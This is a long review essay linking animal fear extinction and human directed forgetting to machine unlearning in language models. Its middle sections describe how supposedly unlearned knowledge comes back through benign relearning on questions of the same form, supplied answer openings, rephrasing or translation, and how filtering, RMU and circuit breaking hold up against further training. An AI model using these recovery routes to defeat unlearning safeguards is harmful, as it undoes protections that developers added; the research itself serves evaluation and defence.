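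Bouton and his colleagues nevertheless found that shocks restored the fear only if the rats received them in the box where they later heard the tone. *Reinstatement of fear to an extinguished conditioned stimulus* (2002) reports that shocks in the extinction box can also restore fear of the tone in a different box. The rats may have associated the tone with the extinction box, and then the box with shocks.

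In people, shocks can revive fear in general rather than one particular memory. *Reinstatement of contextual conditioned anxiety in virtual reality* describes 75 people who had learned that one virtual setting was dangerous and another was safe. After extinction and three unannounced shocks, they startled more in both settings, with no significant difference between them. In *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, only the responses to a safe signal increased. An experimenter who tested only the dangerous signal could mistake general anxiety for the return of a memory. Similarly, when a language model gets better at answering questions in general, it can appear to have recovered forgotten facts.

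### One explanation for all four

Bouton argues that extinction gives the signal a second meaning without removing the first. The signal becomes ambiguous, like a shout of "Fire!", which means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range. The context determines which meaning the animal retrieves, and extinction learning depends more on context than the original learning does. In this account, the passage of time also changes the context, so spontaneous recovery is a form of renewal.

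Experiments with reminders support this account. Presenting a brief cue from extinction again just before the test reduces both spontaneous recovery and renewal. The account also fits reacquisition. A new pairing resembles the original training, so it may retrieve the first meaning, but relearning can be slow if the surroundings keep retrieving the second meaning.

The four effects probably depend on partly different brain mechanisms. *Reversible Inactivation of the Bed Nucleus of the Stria Terminalis Prevents Reinstatement* reports that temporarily switching off this small region in rats prevented reinstatement but not renewal. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf* notes that damage to the hippocampus can have the opposite effect.

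### Why a simple learning rule predicts erasure

Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known mathematical model of conditioning in 1972. Each signal i has a weight w_i, which measures how strongly it predicts the shock. After every trial, the weight changes according to

w_i ← w_i + λ·f_i·(y − ŷ).

Here f_i is 1 if signal i is present and 0 if it is absent, y is 1 if a shock occurs and 0 if not, and λ sets the speed of learning. The prediction ŷ is the sum of the weights of the signals present. The animal learns only when the outcome differs from its prediction.

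Suppose that the tone is the only signal and that training has brought its weight to 1. During extinction y is zero and ŷ equals w, so each trial multiplies the weight by 1 − λ. If λ is 0.3, the weight falls to 0.7, then to 0.49, and after ten trials to about 0.03. The model therefore predicts that extinction reverses the learning and leaves almost nothing that could come back. *The computational nature of memory modification* identifies this prediction as the model's main weakness.

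### Giving the box a weight

Paskewitz and colleagues reply that this criticism applies only to a version of the Rescorla-Wagner model that ignores context. Rescorla and Wagner's paper treated the context as a signal with its own weight. When the model includes that weight and a rule that the prediction cannot fall below zero, extinction in the model is no longer complete erasure.

Suppose that a tone with a weight of 1 undergoes extinction in a new box with a weight of zero. On the first trial the prediction is 1 and no shock comes, so the tone and the box each lose 0.3. The prediction is now 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so on the next trial each loses 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The two weights continue to fall by equal amounts until they cancel:

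| Situation | Tone | Box | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before extinction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After one trial | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| After two trials | 0.58 | −0.42 | 0.16 |
| After many trials | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Tone in another new box | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Extinction box after one shock alone | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Extinction box after a long delay | 0.50 | −0.07 | 0.43 |

The box has become a safety signal. Learning stops once the prediction reaches zero, so further trials in the same box cannot reduce the remaining half of the tone's weight. In another box, the safety signal is absent and fear returns, an effect called renewal. In reinstatement, a shock without the tone raises the weight of the extinction box, and the tone then produces fear there too.

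To explain spontaneous recovery, Paskewitz and colleagues also assume that negative weights shrink by a small fraction ρ at every time step, while positive weights stay the same. They set ρ to 0.002, so a delay of 1,000 steps shrinks the box's weight from −0.5 to −0.07. If positive weights decayed at the same rate, the weights of the tone and the box would still cancel and no fear would return.

An experiment they cite gives the assumption independent support. Rats learned to fear one signal and to treat another as a sign of safety. After 35 days, they feared the first signal as much as rats tested after one day did, but the safety signal calmed them less.

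The example also shows why slow relearning is poor evidence of erasure. If the experimenter pairs the tone with a shock again in the extinction box, the prediction rises from zero to 0.6, as it would for a new tone in a new box. There are no savings, although half of the old weight has survived. In a different box, the prediction would start at 0.5. Bouton likewise reports that relearning is faster after a change of box.

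Changing boxes during extinction should weaken the tone further. In a second new box, the prediction starts at 0.5, and extinction there reduces the tone's weight to 0.25. Extinction in a third box reduces it to 0.125. Experiments have confirmed that extinction in three contexts leaves less fear in a new one. People who fear spiders also benefit from exposure therapy in several settings.

Other results are hard to explain with the model. Bouton and Ricker repeated their experiment with a group of rats that also learned to fear a noise in the second box and then lost that fear there. According to the model, this should have made the second box a safety signal too, and prevented the fear of darkness from returning in it. But the fear returned about as strongly as in the other rats. The animals had apparently learned that a particular signal was safe in a particular box.

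Paskewitz and colleagues can reproduce such effects in their model by adding a weight for each combination of signal and box. However, the model then predicts that the original fear also depends on the box, which is often untrue. It also predicts that extinguishing three signals together protects better against the return of fear than extinguishing two, but an experiment found the opposite.

### An override in a language model

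The Rescorla-Wagner rule is the same calculation as gradient descent on squared error in a linear network like Stone and Jupp's. A neural network could therefore split a correction in the same way. Unlearning may leave much of the earlier association in place and add an override that depends on the wording, format or language of the unlearning data.

The effect could be much stronger than in the example with one tone. Suppose that ten facts each have a weight of 1, and that all ten questions share a form with a weight of zero. Unlearning lowers all ten outputs to zero. The form takes part in every update, so its weight falls ten times as fast as each fact's. When the outputs reach zero, each fact has lost only 1/11 of its weight, while the form has a weight of −10/11. About 91% of each association survives, and any training that removes the form's negative weight will bring back all ten answers.

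Two earlier papers found that ordinary fine-tuning can leave old abilities in place. In one, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained small models on artificial tasks and examined what fine-tuning changed inside them. Fine-tuning usually added a thin layer of processing, which they called a wrapper, that made an ability seem lost, but it rarely altered the underlying ability. The hidden ability returned after a few steps of training on a task that needed it.

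Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed that a fine-tuned model tends to treat a prompt as a request for the task it was fine-tuned on. They therefore made prompts look less like the fine-tuning data, for instance by translating them from English into other languages. Models that had become worse at following a pattern of examples in the prompt after fine-tuning regained some of that ability, although only the cue had changed, as in renewal.

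Researchers have since directly tested methods for removing chosen facts, which were not the main subject of either paper. Several groups recovered supposedly forgotten answers by rephrasing or translating the questions.

### Same form, different authors

The clearest evidence about sentence form comes from *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, which a team at Yonsei University in Seoul released in February 2026. In benign relearning, a model recovers forgotten answers after training on harmless data that doesn't contain them. Earlier work had suggested that data on the same topic was the most effective. The Yonsei team asked whether sentence form mattered more.

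They used a version of Llama 2 that had learned all of TOFU, and made it unlearn everything about ten of the invented authors. The test asked for these authors' full names. One question, for example, gave a birthplace of Kuwait City and a date in 1956, and the answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The team then retrained copies of the unlearned model on one of two sets:

- questions about the same authors that did not ask for their names, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born
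- questions in the same form as the test that asked for the names of other authors, whom the model had not unlearned

The team measured how similar two sentences were in form by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. On average, the questions about other authors were more similar to the test questions (0.45) than those about the same authors were (0.23).

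The table shows the share of forgotten names that came back in one comparison. The last column gives the result for the reference model after the same retraining.

| Retraining steps | Same authors, different form | Other authors, same form | Reference model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The percentages are coarse because the test covered only ten authors, but the difference is large. The reference model scored zero, which shows that neither set revealed the names, so the unlearned model must have kept them. The same ordering appeared with gradient ascent, NPO and a third method, SCRUB, which trains a model to diverge from its original answers on the forget set. SCRUB suppressed the names soonest, but retraining on the same form of question restored them completely. Models that had learned to refuse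 also recovered almost fully within a few steps.

The team then separated each answer into the name and the standard phrasing around it. During unlearning, the phrasing became improbable faster than the names did. This matches the calculation with ten facts, in which most of the change occurs in the shared form. When the team supplied the answer up to the name, the unlearned model completed it correctly about 90% of the time.

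The team repeated the comparison with ten Harry Potter questions, which the model could answer from its original training. After unlearning, descriptions of the main characters had little effect on the model's scores, even though they contained answers to five of the questions. Similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as one asking for Frodo Baggins's birthday, raised the scores to about their original level.

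This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who brought back passages from the Harry Potter books by retraining on general information about Harry Potter. But they used continuous prose for both retraining and testing, whereas the Yonsei team tested short questions. A match in form between retraining and test may have helped in both cases, though neither experiment was designed to compare them.

The earlier evidence that topic matters came from a benchmark called BLUR. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* points out that BLUR's sets differed in size, so models received more updates from some than from others. When it gave every set the same number of updates and recorded each model's best score, most of the advantage of on-topic data disappeared. On Harry Potter questions, even meaningless Latin filler text restored about as much as on-topic text. Similarity in form cannot fully explain this, because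 all three sets scored below 0.2 on this measure. Further training of any kind may have caused some of the recovery.

Another experiment tested whether the retraining data has to resemble the unlearned text or the test questions. The model had unlearned a collection of articles, including a review of enzymes that regulate blood pressure. Retraining on text that imitated the review restored more of the unlearned knowledge than retraining on questions that imitated the test, which suggests that similarity to the unlearned material matters more. But the imitation review also kept some of the original's technical terms, so the two sets differed in topic as well as form.

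### Reinstatement, renewal or a surface likeness?

Benign relearning changes the model's weights, so it is not renewal. Supplying the opening of an answer is closer to renewal, because only the cue changes. The same is true of the TOFU model that had unlearned facts in English but still gave them when questioned in Hindi script.

Retraining on other authors more closely resembles reinstatement. Rescorla and Cunningham restored the fear of a tone by pairing a light with shocks, and the Yonsei team restored the forgotten names by pairing questions about other authors with other names. In the simple model, both procedures raise the weight of something that the trained and untrained items share, without changing the target's own weight.

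However, the rats received the same shock that the tone had once predicted, whereas the model was trained on different names. A closer parallel would be to train the model on the forgotten names without the questions that asked for them. The questions about the same authors came close to this, because they mentioned the names, and they restored nothing. Bouton's rats likewise showed no reinstatement when they received the shocks in one box and heard the tone in another. The agreement is suggestive, but the questions also contained other facts about the authors, so they did not present the names alone.

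In the test with supplied openings, the model gave the name in most cases, even though the question was still in the prompt and an override attached to its form should have suppressed the name. The main obstacle seems to have been that the model could no longer begin the answer in its usual way. This is a deeper difference from fear in rats, because a rat can fear a tone without having to produce anything first, while a language model writes one word after another and may never reach a name if it cannot write the words that normally come before it.

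The similarity to reinstatement therefore lies in how training divides a correction between shared and specific parts. It does not include the memory of a shock that Rescorla and Cunningham proposed, or the decay of safety signals. Many training programs shrink weights slightly at each step, but they shrink positive and negative weights alike. In the simple model, this shrinking alone would not uncover a hidden association.

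### Varying the context of unlearning

If unlearning depends on context, a test in the original wording will overstate how much a model has forgotten, so developers should also test it with other wordings, formats and languages. The results with rephrased questions, Hindi script and supplied openings all support context dependence, but they do not rule out the possibility that the model stores separate copies of the same fact.

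The experiments with several boxes suggest unlearning each fact in varied wordings as a remedy. If each of the ten facts in the earlier calculation had its own form of question, unlearning would leave 50% of each association instead of 91%. A second wording for each fact would reduce this to 25% and a third to 12.5%, but repeating the first wording would not reduce it further.

The Yonsei team tried this on TOFU by having GPT-4o rewrite the questions in different forms while keeping the answers the same. The average similarity between the forget set and the retraining questions fell from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, retraining on other authors restored no names, though it still restored some when the model had unlearned the original questions. Giving the model the opening of the answer recovered 30% of the names after 25 steps of unlearning and none later.

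The varied questions also did less damage to other knowledge. On authors that the model was supposed to remember, its overlap with the correct answers was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions. The team attributes this to the method needing fewer steps. An override triggered by the questions' shared form would also contribute, because it would suppress answers about retained authors whenever questions about them had that form.

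The comparison favours the varied questions in one respect, because the retraining set resembled the original forget set much more than the rewritten one. Rewriting the questions therefore removed the similarity in form that had brought the names back. Retraining on equally varied questions about other authors would be a harder test. If the names still did not return, the unlearning must have affected the associations themselves, whereas their return would mean that the model had learned several overrides instead of one.

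## Directed forgetting: being told to forget during or after learning

An unlearning request names the material a model should lose, so it is more like an instruction to forget than like extinction, which changes behaviour through new experience. People can follow instructions to forget to some extent, and psychologists call the result directed forgetting. What people still remember depends on whether the instruction comes after each item or after a whole list.

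### One word at a time

In the item method, every word has its own instruction. Geiselman and Bagheri (1985), in *Repetition effects in directed forgetting*, showed 21 students 36 short nouns for five seconds each. After each noun, the students saw either an instruction to forget it or a blank slide, which meant that they should memorise it. They then worked on reasoning problems for three minutes before the experimenters asked them to recall all the words, including the ones to forget. The students recalled 58% of the words they had tried to memorise and 10% of the others. When they later saw the words again among new ones, they recognised 86% of the words to memorise and 76% of the words to forget.

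The usual explanation is selective rehearsal. People hold a word in mind until the instruction appears, then keep rehearsing it if told to remember it and stop if told to forget it. The words they stop rehearsing leave weaker memories, so people recall and recognise them less often. The difference between the two sets of words is smaller in recognition, where even a weak memory may be enough.

Forgetting a word on instruction takes more effort than this explanation suggests. Anderson and Hanslmayr (2014), in *Neural mechanisms of motivated forgetting*, review experiments in which people were slower at a second task after being told to forget a word than after being told to remember it. Brain scans showed that when part of the right prefrontal cortex was more active during forgetting, the left hippocampus, which helps to form memories, was less active. Anderson and Hanslmayr infer that people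 actively interrupt the storage of the word, although passive neglect probably contributes too.

### After a whole list

In the list method, people study a complete list before they learn that they can forget it. Abel, Kuchler and colleagues (2021), in *List-method directed forgetting*, gave 400 students in Regensburg a list of 16 words. For half of them, the experimenters then faked a computer crash, said that it was the wrong list and asked them to forget it. Some students in each half went on to learn a second list, while the rest counted backwards. Finally, everyone tried to recall the first list:

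| Next task | Delay before test | Recall after "remember" | Recall after "forget" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second list | 30 seconds | 44.5% | 31.5% |
| Second list | 20 minutes | 37.6% | 26.5% |
| Counting | 30 seconds | 54.6% | 57.3% |
| Counting | 20 minutes | 48.8% | 51.8% |

The instruction to forget impaired recall only when people learned something new afterwards. In a second experiment, 312 students all learned two lists, and the instruction made no difference to their recognition after 30 seconds, 20 minutes or 24 hours.

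People in the list method have already studied each word as if they would need it, so the instruction to forget comes too late to weaken the original learning. The instruction makes the words harder to find, but a recognition test removes the need to find them. The item method therefore seems to reduce what is available in memory, and the list method mainly what is accessible. However, Anderson and Hanslmayr note that the list method can also impair recognition, though often only people's memory of where they encountered a word.

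### Rehearsal, inhibition or a new context

Selective rehearsal could also explain forgetting in the list method if people who expect a test on the first list keep practising it while they learn the second. Geiselman, Bjork and Fishman (1983), in *Disrupted Retrieval in Directed Forgetting*, tested this with words that nobody was trying to learn. Their 64 students heard 48 nouns, alternately memorising one and judging how pleasant the next one was. The students believed that the judgements belonged to a separate study. Halfway through, the experimenters told half of them that the words they had memorised so far were only practice and that they should forget them. These students later recalled fewer words of both kinds from the first half than the others did. Neither group had a reason to rehearse the judged words, so a difference in rehearsal can hardly explain why these students recalled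 fewer of them.

Geiselman and colleagues instead proposed retrieval inhibition, in which the instruction to forget starts a process that blocks access to the earlier words. Bjork and Bjork (1996), in *Continuing Influences of To-Be-Forgotten Information*, argue that the blocked memories stay at essentially full strength. They think blocking helps because it stops old information from interfering with new information, as when someone needs to remember today's parking space and not yesterday's. People told to forget the first half of a list usually recall the second half better, often as well as if there had been no first half.

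A third account, which needs no inhibition, is that people told to forget turn their thoughts to something else, so their mental context at the test no longer matches the one in which they studied the first list. *A neural signature of contextually mediated intentional forgetting* describes an experiment in which Sahakyan and Kelley (2002) asked people, between two lists, to imagine what they would do if they were invisible. This reduced recall of the first list even though nobody had told them to forget it. The account resembles the explanation of renewal, with a change of thoughts in place of a change of box.

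Mulji and Bodner, in *Wiping out memories*, found that an unexpected, unrelated task between the lists could also have the same effect as the instruction to forget. In their experiments, the instruction did not impair memory unless they also told people to concentrate on the second list. Sahakyan and Goodmon, in *Theoretical implications of extralist probes for directed forgetting*, tested memory with related words that had not been on the list, and also concluded that the results favoured an explanation based on context over one based on inhibition.

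However, the imagination task imitates the instruction's effect only for a short time. Abel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which forgetting caused by an imagination task disappeared within 20 minutes, while forgetting caused by an instruction lasted at least a day. A change of thoughts should stop mattering with time, because after a long delay the context at the test is remote from both lists, so the instruction must do more than change what people are thinking about.

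Inhibition and context change may be parts of the same process. In *A neural signature*, scene-related brain activity served as a marker of the earlier context, and it fell more after people were told to forget than after they were told to remember. New thoughts could have pushed the old context out, or people could have suppressed it directly. Anderson and Hanslmayr suggest that people use inhibition to force the change of context. Context change may also play a part in the item method, alongside rehearsal, according to *Directed Forgetting and the Production Effect*.

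### Seeing the words again

If the first list is intact but blocked, a reminder might unblock it. Bjork and Bjork describe an experiment they ran with Arthur Glenberg in 1973. People studied 16 words, received an instruction to remember or forget them, and studied 16 more. They then recalled the second half immediately, after some arithmetic, or after a recognition test in which four words from the first half appeared as wrong options.

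The instruction to forget the first half protected the second half from interference when people were tested immediately or after arithmetic. But after the recognition test, people recalled the second half no better than when they'd had to remember both halves. On the recognition test, they wrongly chose 19% of the old words, compared with 4% of new ones. Bjork and Bjork conclude that encountering a few of the forgotten words released the inhibition.

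It is less clear that seeing a few words again can bring back a whole list. *Part-list reexposure and release of retrieval inhibition* reports that showing people a quarter of the forgotten words left the directed forgetting intact. Showing half or more reduced it, but apparently only the words that people saw again came back. The 1973 experiment also showed people a quarter of the list, but it measured interference with other words, and the four freshly seen words might have caused much of that interference by themselves. Neither result is good evidence of free-lunch learning.

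Bjork and Bjork also cite Geiselman and Bagheri as evidence that people relearn such words readily, but that study used the item method. After the first recall test, students saw most of the words again and had to memorise all of them. Of the words they had failed to recall, they now recalled 45% of those they had first tried to forget and 28% of those they had first tried to remember. The words they had tried and failed to remember might have been the hardest ones. A follow-up therefore compared words to forget with words whose letters people had only counted. After studying the words again, people recalled 49% of the words to forget and 30% of the words whose letters they had counted. Geiselman and Bagheri argue that even the item method involves some inhibition, which the new instruction to memorise the words lifts.

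Another group of students, who had not seen the words before, recalled 40% of the same forget words after studying them once. Their task was easier because they had only 10 to 22 words to learn, so the students who recalled 45% from the longer list probably had some help from memory. The figures do not measure how much effort the old memories saved.

### Leaving text out of the training data

Developers can filter text about an unwanted topic out of the data before training a model, or use unlearning to change the model after training. If the comparison with directed forgetting holds, filtering should leave little or no savings and unlearning should leave more.

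Half of this prediction is true by definition. A model trained without any of the unwanted text is the retrained reference model, so its savings are zero. Experiments are still needed to show whether real filters come close to this and how much of a head start an unlearned model has.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering training data on models with 6.9 billion weights, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They targeted the biology knowledge in the WMDP benchmark, a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a small classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the final phase and removed only 5% of documents there. The filtering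 took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the filtered topic. The filtered models remained substantially resistant to this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with existing post-training safeguards. The main safeguard they compared against was circuit breaking, which fine-tunes a finished model so that unwanted texts no longer produce their usual hidden states.

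The contrast was even clearer after training on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the biology questions. Presumably those models had little hidden knowledge to uncover.

Filtered models can still read and use new information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on 1,000 questions about short summaries of biology papers, and filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood further training together with supplied text. The researchers stress that they studied only one size of model and one kind of knowledge. Other teams have found that filtering out toxic text does not reliably prevent toxic behaviour, possibly because such behaviour doesn't depend on precise facts.

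### The head start after unlearning

Two later studies make it possible to calculate savings. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They counted how many tokens of biology text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an ordinary model. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million, and one trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, so savings after unlearning were (85 − 13)/85, or 85%.

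Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did the same with medicine in models of up to 1.8 billion weights. They compared RMU with three filters. One removed whole medical documents, another replaced individual medical words with a blank marker, and the third left the medical words in place but did not train the model to predict them.

| Study | Model used as the reference | Savings after unlearning |
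|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Trained without biology articles | 85% |
| Shilov and colleagues | Trained without biology and related subjects | 86% |
| Rathi and Radford | Trained without medical documents | 33% |
| Rathi and Radford | Read medical words but did not learn to predict them | 67% |
| Rathi and Radford | Trained with medical words blanked out | 92% |

In every comparison, the unlearned model reached the target sooner than the filtered models, as predicted, even though it started out worse at predicting medical text. The size of this advantage depends heavily on which filtered model is used as the reference. Removing whole documents leaves medical words scattered through the rest of the data, so a reference model trained on that data has already learned some medicine and needs less training to reach the target.

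Models can learn from even the small amount of unwanted text that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French because a few of its English training documents quoted French sentences. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on simple stories in English and Spanish, and filtering out the Spanish quickly became less effective when the filter missed a few Spanish stories.

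Shilov and colleagues also show that early removal is not the only way to avoid savings. In their method, the model learns from biology articles, but the training program lets those articles change only a small set of reserved weights, which the developers set to zero when training ends. Afterwards the model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, as many as the model with the stricter filtering. Savings therefore depend on whether the knowledge has spread through the rest of the network by the time developers remove it.

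### Slow learning without ignorance

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) complicates the case for filtering, because filtering alone gave little protection. Glarou and Jaggi trained models with about a billion weights on educational web pages after removing the documents with the most medical content, which held 20% of the text. After further training on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the filtered model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered one. Applying RMU to the filtered model raised the number of tokens needed to just 150,000.

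The measures differ from those in *Deep Ignorance*, so this is not a failed replication. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning how they are written, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts. But the result does show that a filtered model's resistance depends on what it has to relearn.

Glarou and Jaggi then added gradient ascent steps on some of the removed medical documents at regular intervals throughout training. This model needed 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many as the model trained with filtering alone. It performed almost as well on general text but somewhat worse on biology. Relative to the filtered model, savings were about −1,900%.

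A model that was never trained on medical text should not learn it twenty times more slowly than a filtered model, so the extra resistance must come from training against the text. This is more like a person actively cutting short the storage of a word than never having seen it.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows mathematically that filtering does not determine how fast a model will later learn the documents left out. Complete filtering guarantees only that the model's weights contain no information about those particular documents. The paper also shows that two models can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. Developers who release a model's weights may care mainly about how fast it can learn.

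### A word already read

Filtering is a poor analogy for the item method because a model never processes text that was filtered out of its training data. In the item method, people have already read and understood the word when the instruction to forget it appears, and they later recognise about three quarters of the words they tried to forget.

Rathi and Radford's third filter comes closer to directed forgetting, because the model reads the medical words without learning to predict them, much as a student reads a word and then doesn't rehearse it. This model caught up on medicine with less than a quarter of the training needed by the model whose medical words were blanked out. Rathi and Radford had expected that reading the words might let a model form useful representations of them. The blanks also removed context, which may have slowed the other model for reasons unrelated to memory.

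The comparison between unlearning and the list method also has problems. In experiments at Regensburg, an instruction to forget had no effect unless people then learned a second list. Gradient ascent doesn't require learning new material, because it changes the weights directly.

The test results also differ from what the human results would suggest. If circuit breaking only made knowledge harder to find, it should lower scores less on multiple-choice questions, which display the answer, than on questions without options. O'Brien and colleagues found a slight difference in the opposite direction. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores more than filtering did, while filtering was more effective when the model saw no options. However, multiple-choice questions test whether a model can pick the true answer, not whether it recognizes text from its training. A test closer to the students'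 recognition test would check whether an unlearned model still assigns higher probability to the original documents than to similar documents it was never trained on.

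## Stopping retrieval: the Think/No-Think experiments

In directed forgetting experiments, researchers tell people soon after they study something that they can forget it. Unwanted memories usually cause trouble later, when a reminder brings them back. In 2001, Michael Anderson and Collin Green published an experiment on what happens to a memory when people see a reminder and repeatedly stop themselves from recalling it. They adapted a task in which people hold back a movement, and asked participants to hold back a memory instead.

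### Recalling or stopping on cue

People first learn a few dozen word pairs, such as ordeal–roach, until they can usually give the second word when they see the first. They then see most of the first words again, many times each, in green or red. When "ordeal" is green, they recall "roach". When it is red, they keep looking at "ordeal" but try to stop "roach" from coming to mind. Finally, they take an unexpected test on the second word of every pair, including the words they had tried to keep out of mind.

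Some pairs do not appear in the middle phase. Recall of these baseline pairs shows how much people forget just because time passes. Without this baseline, a gap between green and red words could come entirely from the extra practice with the green ones. Anderson and Green found that people recalled fewer red words than baseline words, an effect called suppression-induced forgetting. It occurred even when people earned money for each correct word, so they were probably not just withholding answers.

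If people do worse when tested with the original cue, "roach" itself may have become harder to recall, or only its link from "ordeal" may have weakened, perhaps because "ordeal" now brings other thoughts to mind. *The impact of retrieval suppression on conceptual implicit memory* (Taubenfeld, Anderson and Levy, 2018) describes how to separate these possibilities with an independent probe, which is a new cue such as "insect" and the letter r. If only the old link has weakened, people should recall "roach" as easily as they recall a baseline word. Many studies have found poorer recall with new cues, which suggests that the memory itself has weakened. However, *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) describes the effect as less robust with independent probes than with the original cues.

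### How reliable is the effect?

Meta-analyses by Clark and colleagues and by Stramaccia and colleagues both found suppression-induced forgetting in healthy people. Niczyporuk describes the average effect in both as small to moderate. The size of the effect depends on who takes part and what they are told to do. Nardo and Anderson (2024), in *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, report two figures from Stramaccia and colleagues' analysis of 96 results from 25 studies. Recall fell by 0.66 standard deviations among healthy people told to stop the memory without thinking of something else, but by only 0.17 among people with psychological disorders or high scores on related traits.

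Nardo and Anderson count more than a hundred published studies and about a dozen failed replications. Bulevich and colleagues reported one of the first failures in 2006. A later online experiment by Wiechert and colleagues found an effect of at most 0.06. The same researchers then found clear forgetting with the identical procedure in a laboratory, but Niczyporuk lists several other studies led by one of them, Ineke Wessel, among the failures. The online setting may not explain the small effect, because another team has found the forgetting effect online.

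A count of published studies can mislead if researchers leave failures unpublished. Clark and colleagues found no sign of this in most of their checks. Stramaccia and colleagues saw a hint of it among healthy participants, but a formal test did not confirm it. A much larger study of the effect, led by both supporters and sceptics, was still under way in December 2025, with about 4,000 people in 21 countries. Nardo and Anderson did not review its final protocol and decline to say whether it follows best practice, so a null result might not end the dispute.

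Most experiments test memory in the same session, so they show little about how long the effect lasts. In one study, people suppressed memories from their own lives and forgot some details immediately, but the effect was gone in tests a few months later and after a year. The benefit of recalling other memories had also disappeared. One session may be too little to change memory for that long in either direction, and these results do not show whether the forgetting lasts for days or weeks.

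### The white bear

An older line of research suggested that suppression backfires. Daniel Wegner and colleagues began it in 1987 by asking people not to think about a white bear and to signal whenever they did. In the later standard version, people first try to avoid the thought and are then free to think about anything. They usually report more thoughts of the bear than people who have not tried to avoid it. Wegner explained this rebound with two processes, an effortful search for other things to think about and monitoring for thoughts of the bear. When the search stops, the monitoring continues and keeps the bear easily accessible.

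Niczyporuk reports that three meta-analyses found a rebound on average, but the opposite effect in 18% to 46% of the cases they covered. In the analysis with the 46% figure, the rebound was no longer statistically significant after a correction for small-study bias, which arises when small studies are published mainly if they find an effect. People's success at avoiding thoughts of the bear while they were trying to remained significant.

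The two tasks also differ in their instructions and in what they measure. The white-bear instructions name the thought to avoid, so people have to keep it in mind to follow them. Experimenters afterwards count how often the thought arises, whereas Think/No-Think experiments test how well people can retrieve a memory on request. Even if the rebound is real, it would therefore not contradict suppression-induced forgetting.

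### Does suppression leave a hidden trace?

Freud and many later clinicians supposed that a suppressed memory continues to influence people without their awareness. Wang, Luppi and colleagues tested this with word puzzles in *Reconsidering unconscious persistence* (2019). In one, the task was to find a word that goes with "measure", "worm" and "video" (the answer was "tape").

Thirty people learned word pairs such as nylon–tape, then suppressed 12 of the second words ten times each. They also attempted 60 puzzles, of which 12 had suppressed words as their answers, 12 had baseline words, and 36 had words the participants had not studied. The experimenters presented the suppression task as a test of attention and the puzzles as a separate test of creativity.

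People solved more puzzles when the answer was a baseline word than when it was a word they had not studied. Suppressed words gave no such advantage. Only six people noticed any connection between the tasks, and excluding them did not change the result. The puzzles did not contain "nylon" or anything closely related to it, so a damaged link from "nylon" to "tape" cannot easily explain the result.

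A second experiment, with 60 other people, complicates this conclusion. Half of them followed the original procedure, and suppressed words again gave no advantage. (The paper gives an identical test statistic for the difference between suppressed and baseline words in both experiments, which may be a misprint.) Before the puzzles, the experimenters told the other half that some of the answers were words they had studied and encouraged them to try remembering those first. For this group, suppressed words helped as much as baseline words did.

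Wang and colleagues suggest that people in this group found the answers through the old cues. They had seen "nylon" ten more times during the suppression phase, so it came to mind easily and led them to "tape". If so, "tape" and its link to "nylon" had survived suppression, even though the suppressed words no longer helped spontaneously. The result also shows a weakness of independent probes, because people can answer a new cue by silently thinking of the old one.

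Taubenfeld and colleagues used a test that gives people less reason to search their memories. Forty students answered questions such as whether a fig is a kind of vehicle. They responded faster to words they had studied, unless they had suppressed those words. In earlier research, studying the words had sped up patients with amnesia as much as healthy people, so this benefit does not require conscious recollection.

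*Suppressing Unwanted Memories Reduces Their Unintended Influences* (Hu, Bergström and colleagues, 2017) reviews similar results with pictures. People usually identify a briefly flashed drawing more easily if they have seen it before, but suppression reduced this advantage. The reduction disappeared when the experimenters showed mirror images of the drawings, which suggests that suppression had affected memory for their exact appearance. However, an experiment on memory for the spelling of words found no such effect. Most of the indirect tests are therefore evidence against a fully intact hidden memory, but they do not show that nothing is left.

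*Suppression weakens unwanted memories via a sustained reduction of neural reactivation*, by Meyer and colleagues (2022), looks for this weakening in brain activity. Thirty-three people learned to associate everyday objects with unpleasant photographs. Before and after the suppression phase, they recalled each photograph in a scanner and rated how vivid the memory was. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish brain activity when people viewed such scenes from activity when they viewed unrecognisable, distorted versions. They used it to estimate how strongly the brain reactivated scene information during recall.

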